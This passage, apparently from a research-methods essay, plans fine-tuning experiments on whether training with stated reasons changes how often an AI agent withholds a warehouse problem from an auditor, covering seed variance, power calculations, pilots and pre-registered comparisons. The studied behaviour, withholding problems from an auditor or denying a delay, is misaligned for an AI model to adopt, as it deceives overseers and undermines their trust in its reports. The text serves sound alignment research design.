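Suppose one model trained on bare examples withholds the problem in 15 per cent of the scenarios and one trained with reasons does so in 11 per cent. With 500 scenarios, these are fairly accurate measurements of the two models. But they are weak evidence that the reasons caused the difference, because chance also shaped each model through the order of the examples and the initial values of any added weights. A second run on the bare examples might have given 11 per cent too. Testing the same two models on more scenarios cannot show how much results vary between training runs.

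Differences between runs can be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. That range was wider than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) is a set of five runs on the same data with harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training on a response style increased stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three seeds, so the range across seeds was larger than the smallest increase.

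Other experiments found much less variation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports very similar results from five runs on differently sampled documents. When Kaplan repeated his training on entirely harmful advice with a new seed, good answers fell by 12.4 points, compared with 12.1 the first time. The spread also depends on what the experimenter measures. Across Kirouane and Petrocheilos' three runs, the models' reasoning stayed in Greek while their accuracy varied by almost eight points. An experimenter therefore has to measure the spread on the test the study will use.

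For k training runs and n test scenarios, the variance of an arm's average is

σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn),

where p is the withholding rate and σ is the standard deviation between runs. The first term comes from differences between runs, and the second from testing each model on a limited number of scenarios. With p = 15 per cent, σ = 4 points, k = 4 and n = 500,

0.04²/4 + (0.15 × 0.85)/(4 × 500) = 0.000400 + 0.000064 = 0.000464.

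The standard error is the square root of this, about 2.2 points, and the seeds account for 86 per cent of the variance. Testing each model on 5,000 scenarios would reduce the standard error only to 2.0 points, but doubling the number of runs would reduce it to 1.5.

The formula treats the scenarios as independent, so its second term is too small if the 500 prompts are 100 situations worded five ways each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using standard errors that account for such groups and comparing two models question by question when both answer the same questions. Both are good practice, but neither can make up for having too few training runs.

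To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two arms at the 5 per cent significance level, each arm needs about

k = 2 × 2.8² × [σ² + p(1 − p)/n] / d²

runs. For a 3-point difference, k is 33. For a 10-point difference the formula gives 3, but with so few runs the experimenter also has to estimate σ from the results. A t-test allows for that uncertainty and needs about five runs per arm. Raising the number of scenarios from 500 to 5,000 lowers the 33 only to 29.

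These numbers depend heavily on σ. If σ were 1 point, seven runs per arm would be enough to detect a 3-point difference, and extra scenarios would help a good deal. If it were 8 points, the same comparison would take 116 per arm. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that three runs are too few to measure σ. Their estimate of 4.4 points has a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Eight arms with five runs each give a much better estimate, provided the spread is similar in all of them. If the pooled value were 4 points, the interval would run from about 3.2 to 5.3. The researchers should also publish the result of every run, because an average would hide differences between runs. Two of the Greek models, for example, scored almost the same, and the third scored far lower.

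### What to cut first

Running each of the eight arms five times would take 40 runs and about 390 million tokens in total. Baines and colleagues used roughly the same number of tokens to midtrain a single copy of GLM-4.5-Air, counting the general text they mixed in. Studying reasons with repeated runs therefore takes far fewer tokens when the reasons are inside short responses than when they are in documents.

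A group that can't afford 40 runs should drop arms before it cuts runs per arm. With one run per arm, the standard error of a difference is about 6 points, and the results can't show how much runs vary. The arm with shuffled reasons can go first, because test scenarios that avoid the vocabulary of the reasons serve much of the same purpose. The arm with the larger set of bare examples can go next. It helps a developer decide how to spend money, but its extra situations make it a poor measure of the effect of reasons.

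Cutting the two discretion arms is a more serious loss, because the neutral tasks are then the only check on a general change in ability. The ordinary bare arm can be cut last. The remaining three arms (reasons, placebo text and subrules) need 15 runs and are still a better-controlled test of reasons than any published so far. Detecting a 3-point difference among them would take 99 runs.

### The order of work

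At the end of their paper, Baines and colleagues recommend trying a new setting on a public chat model before running the full training. They skipped this step at first and lost staff time and computing time. For openness, a pilot could train two models on 1,000 examples each, without reasons, one for openness and one for discretion. If the two models behave alike on practice scenarios, either the examples don't teach the values or the scenarios don't distinguish them, and adding reasons would be premature.

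Next, the experimenter should find out what the starting model already tends to do. Baines and colleagues, who used prices to balance their two motives, also had to widen the price differences because the models did not reliably act on small ones. In the warehouse case, the experimenter can vary the consequences of messaging the auditor. The warehouse might face no penalty, receive a warning or lose a contract. The experimenter can adjust this until the starting model reports the problem about half the time.

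Training on bare examples might then reduce the withholding rate to about 15 per cent, the rate of harmful behaviour that remained after Kutasov and colleagues trained on plain honeypot responses. This leaves room for a 10-point improvement. If the pilot rate is already 5 per cent, the scenarios are too easy.

Some checks should work like the unit tests that programmers write for software, with cases so simple that only one result is acceptable:

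- If the auditor asks whether any check was late, open and discreet models should both say yes.
- If every check was on time, neither should report a delay.
- If a standing order requires a report of every delay, both should send one.

A discreet model that denied the delay would have learned to deceive, and the comparison between the two values would no longer be fair. Baines and colleagues found the gap in their first Charter by running a set of evaluations on a trained model, and they advise researchers to choose such checks in advance.

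The test itself also needs checking. Kaplan sampled every model's answers twice and compared the two samples, which should differ only by chance. On one of his tests, two of 40 comparisons gave a significant difference, about as many as a 5 per cent error rate should produce. To check that the test can detect a real effect, researchers can, for example, add a system prompt that orders the agent to report every problem, which should sharply reduce the withholding rate. If it does not, the test is unlikely to detect the effect of reasons either.

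After the pilot, the experimenter should write new scenarios for the final test. Kaplan chose one of his measures because it had fallen by about 18 points in a preliminary run, but it fell by only 12 points with new questions. Experimenters who rely on a pilot result to decide how many runs they need will therefore tend to plan too few.

Before the final runs, the researchers should write down their predictions, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the smallest difference they would care about. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that choosing training examples for their structure would beat a random choice by more than 2 points. Choosing for structure scored 69.5 per cent and random choice scored 69.0. Without the 2-point threshold, they might have presented the half-point difference as a small success.

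Naming the main comparisons in advance also makes real effects easier to detect. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, can apply Holm's correction to every pair of models. Eight arms make 28 pairs, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/28, or about 0.002. With only three planned comparisons, the smallest has to be below 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05. Even then, detecting a 3-point difference at the strictest of these thresholds takes about 44 runs per arm. The three comparisons should be reasons against placebo text, reasons against subrules, and the effect of reasons on the gap between openness and discretion.

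### Which results would count for reasons?

The table shows four invented sets of results. The figures are withholding rates in per cent, so lower is better.

| Arm | Reasons add something | Guidance is enough | Extra text is enough | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare examples | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Placebo text | 14 | 14 | 5 | 15 |
| Shuffled reasons | 14 | 13 | 5 | 14 |
| Subrules | 13 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
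| Reasons | 3 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The first set would be strong evidence for reasons, especially if the gap between reasons and subrules appeared in scenarios that both settle. The third and fourth sets would count against reasons.

The second set would be evidence against the claim that a justification adds anything beyond the guidance it implies, but not against the claim that reasons work *by* giving guidance. The researchers should therefore state beforehand which claim they are testing.

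Five runs per arm could establish the 10-point gap in the first set, but not that arms are equal in the others. Under the same assumptions as before, the 90 per cent confidence interval for a difference between two arms would extend about 5 points either way. Even if two arms had identical observed averages, the true difference could be more than 3 points. That result would not be evidence for or against an effect of reasons, so a study built only to detect large effects should not report that reasons make no difference. With 33 runs per arm, the interval would extend about 1.8 points either way, narrow enough to rule out a 3-point difference if the averages are close.

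The discretion arms can also show that an apparent success is spurious. Suppose that, with bare examples, the open model withholds the problem in 15 per cent of scenarios and the discreet model in 70 per cent, a gap of 55 points. If adding reasons changes these rates to 5 and 82 per cent, the gap grows to 77 points, and each set of reasons has strengthened the value it supports. If the rates instead become 5 and 60 per cent, the gap is still 55 points. The open model has improved by 10 points in both cases, but in the second the discreet model also reports more problems, contrary to the reasons it was trained on. The 10-point improvement is then part of a shift common to both models, so it is not evidence that reasons teach a value.
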